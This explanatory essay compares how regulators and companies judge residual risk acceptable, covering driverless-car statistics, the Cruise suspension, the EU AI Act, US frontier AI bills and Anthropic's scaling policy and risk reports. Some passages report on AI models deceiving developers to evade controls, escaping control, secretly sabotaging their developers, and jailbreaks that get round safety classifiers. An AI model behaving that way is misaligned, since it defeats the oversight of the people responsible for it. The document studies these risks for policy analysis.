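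The British government decided against a numerical target because small trials would not produce enough data and crash statistics arrive only after a car is on the road. It would instead assess how a car behaves, such as how well it anticipates hazards. In *Automated vehicles*, the government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a car could pass every behavioural test and still have a rare fault that no human driver has. The government would have to look for such faults through its annual monitoring.

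American federal law defines vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk, but manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) explains that the agency had mainly issued recommendations to developers and would deal with unreasonable risks as deployment began. The agency also requires companies to report crashes. A separate UN text covers countries like the United States, but it would bind American manufacturers only if the government adopted it into federal rules. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that this text too relies on a safety case and sets no single performance figure.

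### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the zero-failure rule to calculate how many miles driverless cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher. They also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the cars' failure rate to within 20%, and how many to show that it was 20% lower than the human rate.

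| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if there are no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

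The last row gives the company an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Kalra and Paddock found these distances with the formula:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

Here n is the number of miles, H is the human failure rate per mile and λ is the cars' failure rate per mile. The first number in the brackets comes from the 95% confidence level and the second from the 80% chance of success. As λ approaches H, the denominator approaches zero and the required distance grows without limit. Demonstrating a 5% improvement over human drivers takes 215 billion miles, while demonstrating a large improvement takes far fewer.

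A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not use test driving alone to show, before release, that their cars were safe enough. As with new airliners, most of the evidence would have to come after the cars began carrying passengers. The death rate for human drivers might also change in the meantime, as it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

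### What Waymo's record settles

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. A peer-reviewed study from 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. It compared Waymo's reported crashes with police records for similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places. It found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death.

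Waymo has since applied much the same method to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026. The table shows how many crashes average human drivers would have had over that distance. The intervals are approximate and don't account for uncertainty in the human figure.

| Crash outcome | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
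| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in a head-on crash | 13 | 9 | 31% | From 68% fewer to 31% more |

The first three results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on these streets. The fourth is inconclusive, because a fleet no better than human drivers would have nine or fewer such crashes about one time in six.

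Results for single cities can also mislead. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, a 100% reduction, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time by luck alone.

Deaths are still too rare for Waymo's mileage to show how its fatality rate compares with that of human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even if nobody had died in a Waymo crash, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock require, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The published figures also combine deaths with serious injuries, and the national rate isn't the right comparison for city taxis because it includes motorways and country roads.

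The record is no better as evidence about a fault or cyberattack that affects every car at once. Like hospital systems built on one foundation model, Waymo's cars share software, and millions of uneventful miles do not rule out a single failure that causes many crashes. Analysts have also raised the limitation that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz 2026).

### Choosing the human benchmark

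The size of the reduction depends on the human benchmark. An estimated 32% of American injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. *Do Time of Day and Day of Week Matter*, a Waymo study covering 127 million miles, found that human crash rates were highest at night and at weekends, so a taxi service busiest at those times needs a different benchmark from one that mostly carries commuters.

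Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. The reduction was 90% when the comparison was with drivers of new cars with modern driver-assistance features, so better vehicles explain little of the difference. Waymo took part in the study.

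In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group, found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes (Streetsblog USA, *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, 2026). For all crashes, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, perhaps because of inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examined the mix of crash types across all companies that report to federal regulators. It does not measure crash rates, but its results are consistent with a particularly large reduction at intersections.

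These studies are most relevant to whether there is a positive risk balance. They don't show how Waymo compares with careful and competent drivers, because the human figures include people who were drunk or looking at their phones. With 95% fewer serious crashes, Waymo would probably meet that standard too, but a company whose cars were 30% better than average might not. The British government also cautions that Waymo's results may not apply to other companies.

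### How Waymo approves new software

Waymo decides for itself when a new version of its software is ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo employees, describes twelve criteria the company uses. Several concern how the car drives. For example, engineers simulate dangerous situations that other road users have caused, and compare the software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the conflict. This model is fairly close to the careful and competent driver. Engineers also predict collision rates from simulations and past driving, and check how the car behaves around cyclists and pedestrians. Other criteria concern the work itself, such as whether staff have finished analysing hazards and dealt with known bugs.

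Senior staff at Waymo weigh the results together in a qualitative judgment. They don't combine them into one probability of harm because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet do this for so many different sources of risk. No single criterion decides the outcome, although one event can block a release and has in the past.

To address risks that nobody has listed, Waymo tracks how often its engineers discover new situations that could cause severe injuries. If discoveries become rare, that is some evidence that the list is nearly complete, so the discovery rate offers a way to measure the completeness Rushby demands. But discoveries can also become rare because engineers keep looking in the same places.

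The people responsible for each method report to a steering committee, which recommends a decision to a Safety Board. The board approves the targets before the evaluation begins, so nobody can lower them after seeing the results. A separate team writes the safety case to reduce bias, and another reviewer checks it. All of them work within Waymo. Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets, though they think industry and regulators will eventually have to agree on minimum figures.

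The board can also limit a release, for instance by excluding dense fog, introducing the software gradually or capping how many miles the fleet may drive. Favarò and colleagues count a mileage cap as a way to control residual risk. A cap limits how many people the cars are likely to hurt, but it doesn't make crossing in front of one any safer, and a fleet could stay within its cap and still drive worse than a careful person.

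### What an update does to the evidence

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Lorenzo Strigini points out that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo's miles come from successive software versions, so they aren't one long test of the version now on the road.

Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or roughly 17 million a month. At that rate, one software version would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles. If Waymo replaced it every two months, no version would get past about 34 million. If nobody suffered a serious injury in those miles, they would be enough to show that the version had less than half the human rate of serious crashes, but far too few to show the same for deaths.

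Miles driven on earlier software versions still provide some evidence. If an update changes only how the car pulls away from the kerb, its record at traffic lights remains good evidence, as long as tests show nothing else has changed. Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo uses data from previous versions where the behaviour remains relevant, and checks whether each new version is worse at anything.

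Suppose the old software had one serious crash every 90 million miles, about the rate in Waymo's record. Engineers are 99% sure that an update is just as good, but if they are wrong, it will cause a serious crash every million miles. The average risk per million miles is then:

0.99 × (1/90) + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.021

This is nearly twice the old rate, and about half of it comes from the 1% chance of a bad update. It is still a tenth of the human rate, so the company could reasonably release the software. But it couldn't claim the old version's record for the new one.

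Releasing the bad version to a small part of the fleet first would prevent most of the harm, but the company might see no serious crash before it expanded the release. The version would cause a serious crash about every two days if the whole fleet used it, but only about once every six months if 1% did. The company therefore has to watch for milder, more frequent problems, such as near misses, and know which of them predict serious crashes.

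### Why California suspended Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors company, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. The state's utilities commission authorised the service in August 2023, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. A deployment permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also let Cruise operate commercially on public roads with nobody at the wheel. The permit did not certify a crash rate, and the DMV could suspend it immediately on seeing an unreasonable risk to public safety.

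On 2 October 2023 a vehicle hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), this second movement increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it.

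A careful driver might also have hit the pedestrian, but would have been very unlikely to drive on without finding out where they were. One crash barely changes an estimate of how often a fleet crashes. It can still be a defeater for the claim that the cars respond safely after hitting someone, because other cars with the same software might do the same.

The DMV's first ground for the suspension was that Cruise's vehicles "are not safe for the public's operation". It explained more cautiously that they "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. The finding makes more sense as a judgment that the DMV no longer had good enough grounds for letting the cars operate than as a claim that they were more dangerous than human drivers. The DMV did not know that they were, and one crash could not have shown it. To get its permit restored, Cruise had to show the DMV that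 it had corrected the problems.

The second ground was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV says that at a meeting the day after the crash, it saw a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise didn't mention that the car had then moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. It suspended the permit on 24 October, so Cruise could continue its commercial service for three weeks after the crash.

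The DMV also suspended Cruise's permit to test cars without a driver. Its companion *Order of Suspension* treated Cruise's withholding of the footage as itself making the tests an unreasonable risk to the public. This stopped the DMV from judging how dangerous the cars were, though it did not change how they drove. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

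Cruise could perhaps still have claimed a positive risk balance after the crash, since one more injury would have barely changed its average. But the DMV would have had to calculate that average largely from Cruise's own reports, which it now had reason to doubt.

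## Laws written for AI in the European Union and the United States

California could suspend Cruise because the company needed a permit to put its cars on the road. Laws that cover AI in general rarely require such a permit. The European Union's AI Act requires most developers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk of their own systems. Three American states require developers of frontier AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Members of Congress have proposed letting the federal government block a model, but they disagree about whether a developer should need approval first.

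### Who judges that the risk is acceptable

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, including AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring and policing. Under Article 9, the provider, which is the company that puts such a system on the market, must manage the system's risks for as long as people use it. The provider must list the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how serious they are in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them until the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable".

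That phrase doesn't specify who makes the judgment, but the Act makes the provider responsible for meeting the requirement. Suppose a company sells an AI system that decides which emergency calls firefighters answer first. It finds five hazards, such as background noise and unfamiliar accents, and each wrongly delays help on 1 call in 10,000. In a city with 40,000 calls a year, each hazard delays about 4 calls, and the five together delay about 20. The company has to judge that 4 delayed calls a year are acceptable for each hazard and that 20 are acceptable overall.

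The Act sets no limit for either figure. It requires the company to test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, but the company chooses the thresholds, and the Act doesn't specify a confidence level. Article 9 calls, in nearly those words, for a judgment that the risk is acceptable, and it doesn't require anyone to know that the system is safe.

The Act is stricter than ALARP in one respect, because it requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", with no mention of cost. Read literally, this would require the company to spend €10 million to prevent one delayed call a century. Regulators may well read it less literally, since the Act also requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

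The Act is more lenient in another respect. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so the provider arguably never has to judge whether a risk it cannot reasonably reduce is acceptable. The British regulator HSE's upper limit applies to such risks even when no further precaution is practicable.

### What the CE mark asserts

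For most high-risk uses, including the emergency-call system, the provider checks its own compliance. It takes sole responsibility for declaring that the system conforms to the Act, signs the declaration and adds the CE mark, which is also used on toys and machinery sold in Europe. It must also keep technical documents and show an authority, on request, that the system complies.

An outside organisation called a notified body assesses the system in two main cases. One is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, if the provider hasn't fully applied official technical standards. The other is products whose existing safety laws require outside assessment. The ventilator system would probably fall into this second group, because European law requires outside assessment for riskier medical devices. The same mark can therefore be based on a notified body's examination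 or only on the provider's own declaration.

A provider that affixes the mark claims that its system meets the Act's requirements, which is a narrower claim than "this system is safe". The claim can be true even if the system is dangerous. Under the Act, if an authority finds that a system complies with every requirement but still presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, the authority must make the provider deal with that risk.

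How easily a provider can know that the mark is accurate depends on how one reads Article 9. If the article requires only that the provider made a judgment, the provider can check its own minutes. If it requires the judgment to be correct, the provider is in the same position as the hospital's safety committee, which could have good evidence and still be wrong. The second reading gives other people much more reason to rely on the mark. A middle reading, that the provider must be able to defend its judgment, fits best with its duty to demonstrate compliance to an authority.

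### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed on amendments in May 2026 that will delay them.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| The European Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 |
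| Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and emergency calls | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| Requirements for AI in regulated products | August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

As of December 2026, no provider has had to judge its system's residual risk acceptable under Article 9. A system already on the market when the requirements take effect will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly.

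A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until October 2025. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's official journal, a provider that follows it benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which an authority has to overcome if it thinks the system breaks the rules.

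A risk management standard will probably describe how to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It could require the emergency-call company to record each hazard, test for it and have a senior manager approve the result, but it is much less likely to set the number of delayed calls a city should accept. A provider could follow the standard completely and still choose a limit that most residents would reject.

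### Developers' own criteria for systemic risk

A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. The Act presumes a model is capable enough to pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

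The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer defines measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The developer itself then applies these criteria to its model, with a safety margin, and may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable.

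Suppose a developer tests whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It sets the unacceptable tier at solving 70 of 100 laboratory problems, but adds a margin by failing any model that solves 60 or more. The model solves 55. If the problems are a random sample of those that matter, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 45% to 65%. The upper end is below the tier but above the developer's cut-off. The model passes if the developer meant the margin to cover this statistical uncertainty, but fails if the margin was only for other doubts, such as whether written problems resemble laboratory work. Developers who follow the Code must allow for uncertainty, but the Code doesn't set the size of the margin.

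The developer must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model that justifies the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are defeaters, and listing them lets the AI Office watch for them. For example, if the biological-weapons finding assumes that nobody can remove the model's safeguards, a published method for removing them would undermine that finding. Signatories must also let qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it closely resembles one already shown to be safe enough or they have looked for an evaluator and failed to find one.

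Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer's judgment that the risk is acceptable is therefore not final. But the Commission has no numerical risk threshold of its own to compare with the developer's risk tiers, so it would have to argue that the developer's criteria were unreasonable or that the developer had misapplied them.

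### What three American states require

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. An early version required "reasonable assurance", the standard for American nuclear reactors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators shifted from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy.

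California's SB 53 was the first of three similar state laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes their definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical, apart from an audit requirement in Illinois.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | September 2025 | December 2025, rewritten in 2026 | July 2026 |
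| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Large developers publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| State must find a model safe before release | No | No | No |

New York came closest to a different answer in June 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade large developers to release a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments removed the ban by replacing the bill's text with one modelled on California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result an "overhauled" Act. New York also dropped an audit requirement, after what the NYU Stern Center for Business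 and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes as months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

Even the original ban would not have required anyone's approval before release. The developer would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state's attorney general could have sued if they disagreed. A court could then have ruled on the risk itself, whereas under the current law it can rule on whether the developer published its framework, followed it and reported truthfully.

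These laws have more force than a duty only to publish a framework, because companies must also follow the framework they publish. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model that reaches some threshold, releasing one anyway breaks the law. However, the company writes its own framework and can change it. California requires the company to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, but the state cannot reject the change.

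California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and someone later shows that it can, the developer has not broken this rule as long as it sincerely believed the claim and had good grounds for it. California's rule is therefore close to Lackey's rule of reasonable belief, with an added requirement of sincerity, and is not the knowledge norm.

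Illinois adds an independent audit, which large developers will need every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the company complies with its own standards. If a company promises in its framework to run 50 tests for dangerous biological knowledge, the auditor can establish, and may well know, that it ran all 50. The audit does not cover whether 50 tests are enough. DO-178C's objectives for airliner software have a similar limitation, but the industry agrees on those objectives, whereas each AI company writes its own standards.

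The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to American securities law, under which companies disclose their risks and buyers decide whether to accept them. The comparison shows a weakness in relying on disclosure, because an investor who ignores a company's disclosures mostly loses their own money, while the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic may never have used the model or had a chance to refuse the risk.

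### Collecting evidence before setting a standard

The best argument for these laws is that nobody yet knows what standard to set. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too soon, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. California trusts companies to design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check and use to write better rules later.

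Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, reject that degree of trust. In a September letter to the Senate, they argued that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that the government should set binding standards. Ziosi also regards California's law as a first step, and the two sides differ mainly over whether there is time to collect more evidence.

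The state laws also produce less evidence than the argument for them requires. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares them with an early federal draft, points out that they generally count something as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death or injury. They make an exception for a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. If a model escaped its developer's control without deceiving anyone, and engineers stopped it before it hurt anybody, the developer might not have to report it. Regulators of aircraft and driverless cars use near misses like this to learn about rare disasters before they happen.

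### The FRONTIER Act: benefits against catastrophe

None of the three main proposals in Congress had become law by 4 December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first, the FRONTIER Act, in July, and Trahan has since revised it. Of all these measures, the July version defines acceptable risk most explicitly. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

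Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $5 trillion. If B is the benefit, L the loss and p the probability of the disaster, the risk is acceptable when:

B > p × L

So p must be below 1%. If experts' estimates of p range from 0.1% to 5%, the expected loss is between $5 billion and $250 billion, and the test is inconclusive, as with the forklift brakes.

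The definition resembles the FDA's for medical devices. But a patient who accepts a risky implant also receives the benefit, whereas people who die in a cyberattack may have gained nothing from the model involved. The definition also requires less than ALARP. At a probability of 0.1%, the model passes with an expected loss of $5 billion. If a $10 million filter would halve that loss, ALARP would require the developer to install it, but this definition alone would not.

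Under the July bill, the largest developers would have to hire a verifier, a private organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether their mitigation is acceptable. The verifier would report at least every six months. Its lead assessor would certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the verifier is qualified and free from conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the rules, but not that the model is safe. A careful person could know most of what the certification covers, so it is easier to justify than the forklift inspector's.

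The rules for the verifier's licence are much harsher. The department would have to revoke it if models the verifier had approved failed to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. A reasonable mistake would not be a defence, so the rule is as strict as the knowledge norm. This gives verifiers a strong reason to be cautious, but it may discourage competent ones from applying.

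The July bill does not require a favourable report before a model's release, but an unfavourable one could lead to corrective action. To suspend or restrict a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find in writing that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew the final order. The developer could demand a quick hearing, and the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order.

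The bill defines "imminent" more loosely than the word suggests. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is one that is foreseeable and material. A model that might help terrorists build a weapon in three years presents that risk today, so on a literal reading the Secretary could block it now. The developer would reply that "imminent" must mean the disaster is close. A judge would have to choose between these readings, and that choice could affect the outcome more than any test result.

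### Approval before release or a power to stop

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. The revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards. It leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two, whereas the July version would have overridden closely related state laws.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before their release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also describes an emergency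 power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. It is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verifiers would do the testing, rather than government staff.

| Proposal | Test | Who has to make the case |
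|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The government may block a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models must meet government standards, and the Secretary may block one that seems unacceptably dangerous | Probably the developer for the standards and the government for an emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval before release | Probably the developer |

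The entries marked "probably" follow from how such schemes usually work. A licence applicant normally has to show that they qualify, and a government that orders a business to stop normally has to justify the order. Maloy says of the SAFE AI Act that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. The final wording of either bill could assign the burden of proof differently.

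The burden of proof determines the outcome when the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion, which is common for frontier models. Suppose one evaluator finds a model acceptable, another finds it dangerous and a third thinks nobody can tell. Even with the same evidence and test, the model will probably stay on the market if the Secretary must prove the danger, and stay off it if the developer must prove that the risk is acceptable. The Coal Board lost *Edwards* because it bore the burden of proof. Putting the burden on the developer would likewise make unquantified risk count against the party best able to investigate it, but useful models may wait a long time for evidence that nobody knows how to produce.

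Federal review before release is currently voluntary under Executive Order 14409. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) calls the administration's standards for evaluating a model's national security risk opaque. If outsiders don't know the standard, they can't tell what a favourable review establishes. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the current approach, which might at least oblige the government to state its standard.

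Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but its timing could weaken it. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a model it had reason to think dangerous, but it would not yet have the evaluators or standards meant to help it judge the danger.

In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a separate bill but had not published its text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block some models it judged unsafe and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. It would also impose a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A developer could satisfy a duty worded that way by trying hard and still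 release a model whose risk was too high.

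## Frontier AI developers judging their own models

Companies that build frontier models already judge for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. In May 2025, Anthropic judged its model Claude Opus 4 safe enough to release without knowing whether it had reached a level of capability that the company considered dangerous.

### Releasing a model without ruling out the danger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework dating from 2023, set capability thresholds for abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, such as helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in its announcement that a model needed stronger safeguards if it reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one.

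| What Anthropic could establish about the model | Safeguards under the policy |
|---|---|
| It is well below the threshold | Ordinary |
| Nobody can tell | Stronger |
| It has reached the threshold | Stronger |

Anthropic had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger safeguards. It could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 needed them, so it released that model with them. The system card shows that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 with the ordinary safeguards.

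To use the ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to be able to say something close to "we know that this model cannot do that". A reasonable belief that the model was slightly below the threshold would not have been enough, because the policy also required a margin. The knowledge norm would also have barred the company from asserting that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, but the company didn't need to assert this to release the model. An inspector who cannot certify a forklift normally keeps it out of the warehouse, whereas Anthropic's policy allowed the company to release the model with stronger safeguards.

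The release still depended on two other claims. Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for an even higher level of protection for Claude Opus 4, and that the new safeguards worked. These safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI programs that check questions and answers and block dangerous ones, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic's tests suggested that the classifiers could substantially reduce successful jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. The company expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to respond quickly, so its confidence in the safeguards was a judgment that the remaining risk was acceptable.

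Safeguards also have to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover conversations by Anthropic's contractors for eleven months from May 2025, a gap the company disclosed in August 2026. The rule in the table was cautious, but anyone relying on it also needed evidence that Anthropic was applying the safeguards everywhere.

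### From safety levels to risk reports

A requirement that developers rule out danger becomes harder to satisfy as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling out that threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage, in which the model would secretly work against the company's aims.

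Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains why the company no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

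That could be true, and Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen. But someone who asks whether a model's residual risk is acceptable wants to know how dangerous the model is, and "less dangerous than leaving the field to our rivals" could be correct at almost any level of risk. Similarly, a warehouse worker would learn little about a forklift's safety from a certificate that only compared it with a worse manufacturer's.

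Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports, which describe what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what the company is doing about it. They also explain why it believes the models' benefits justify the risks. The FDA applies a similar test to medical devices, but here the company itself weighs the benefits against the risks. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety, for example that a model will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It concedes that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

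Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, covers models up to 15 July. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, will cause a catastrophe. The rating rose from "very low" to "low", and the report supports it with eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and another is that the company's precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. The seventh is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Rushby would approve of stating this claim openly, because critics then know what to attack.

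Two readers can accept every sentence of the argument and still disagree tenfold about the risk, because they can interpret "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" differently. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 80%. The chance of undetected misalignment that the precautions would fail to contain is then 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2%. A reader who takes the same words to mean 5% and 60% gets 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%.

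METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered an early one, in which Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible". In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is the kind of service experience that Downer thinks makes airliners safe. It is useful evidence, but it comes only after release, and a few weeks without a major incident are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. It is also unavailable for a model that a company uses only internally, like one that Anthropic disclosed in the August report.

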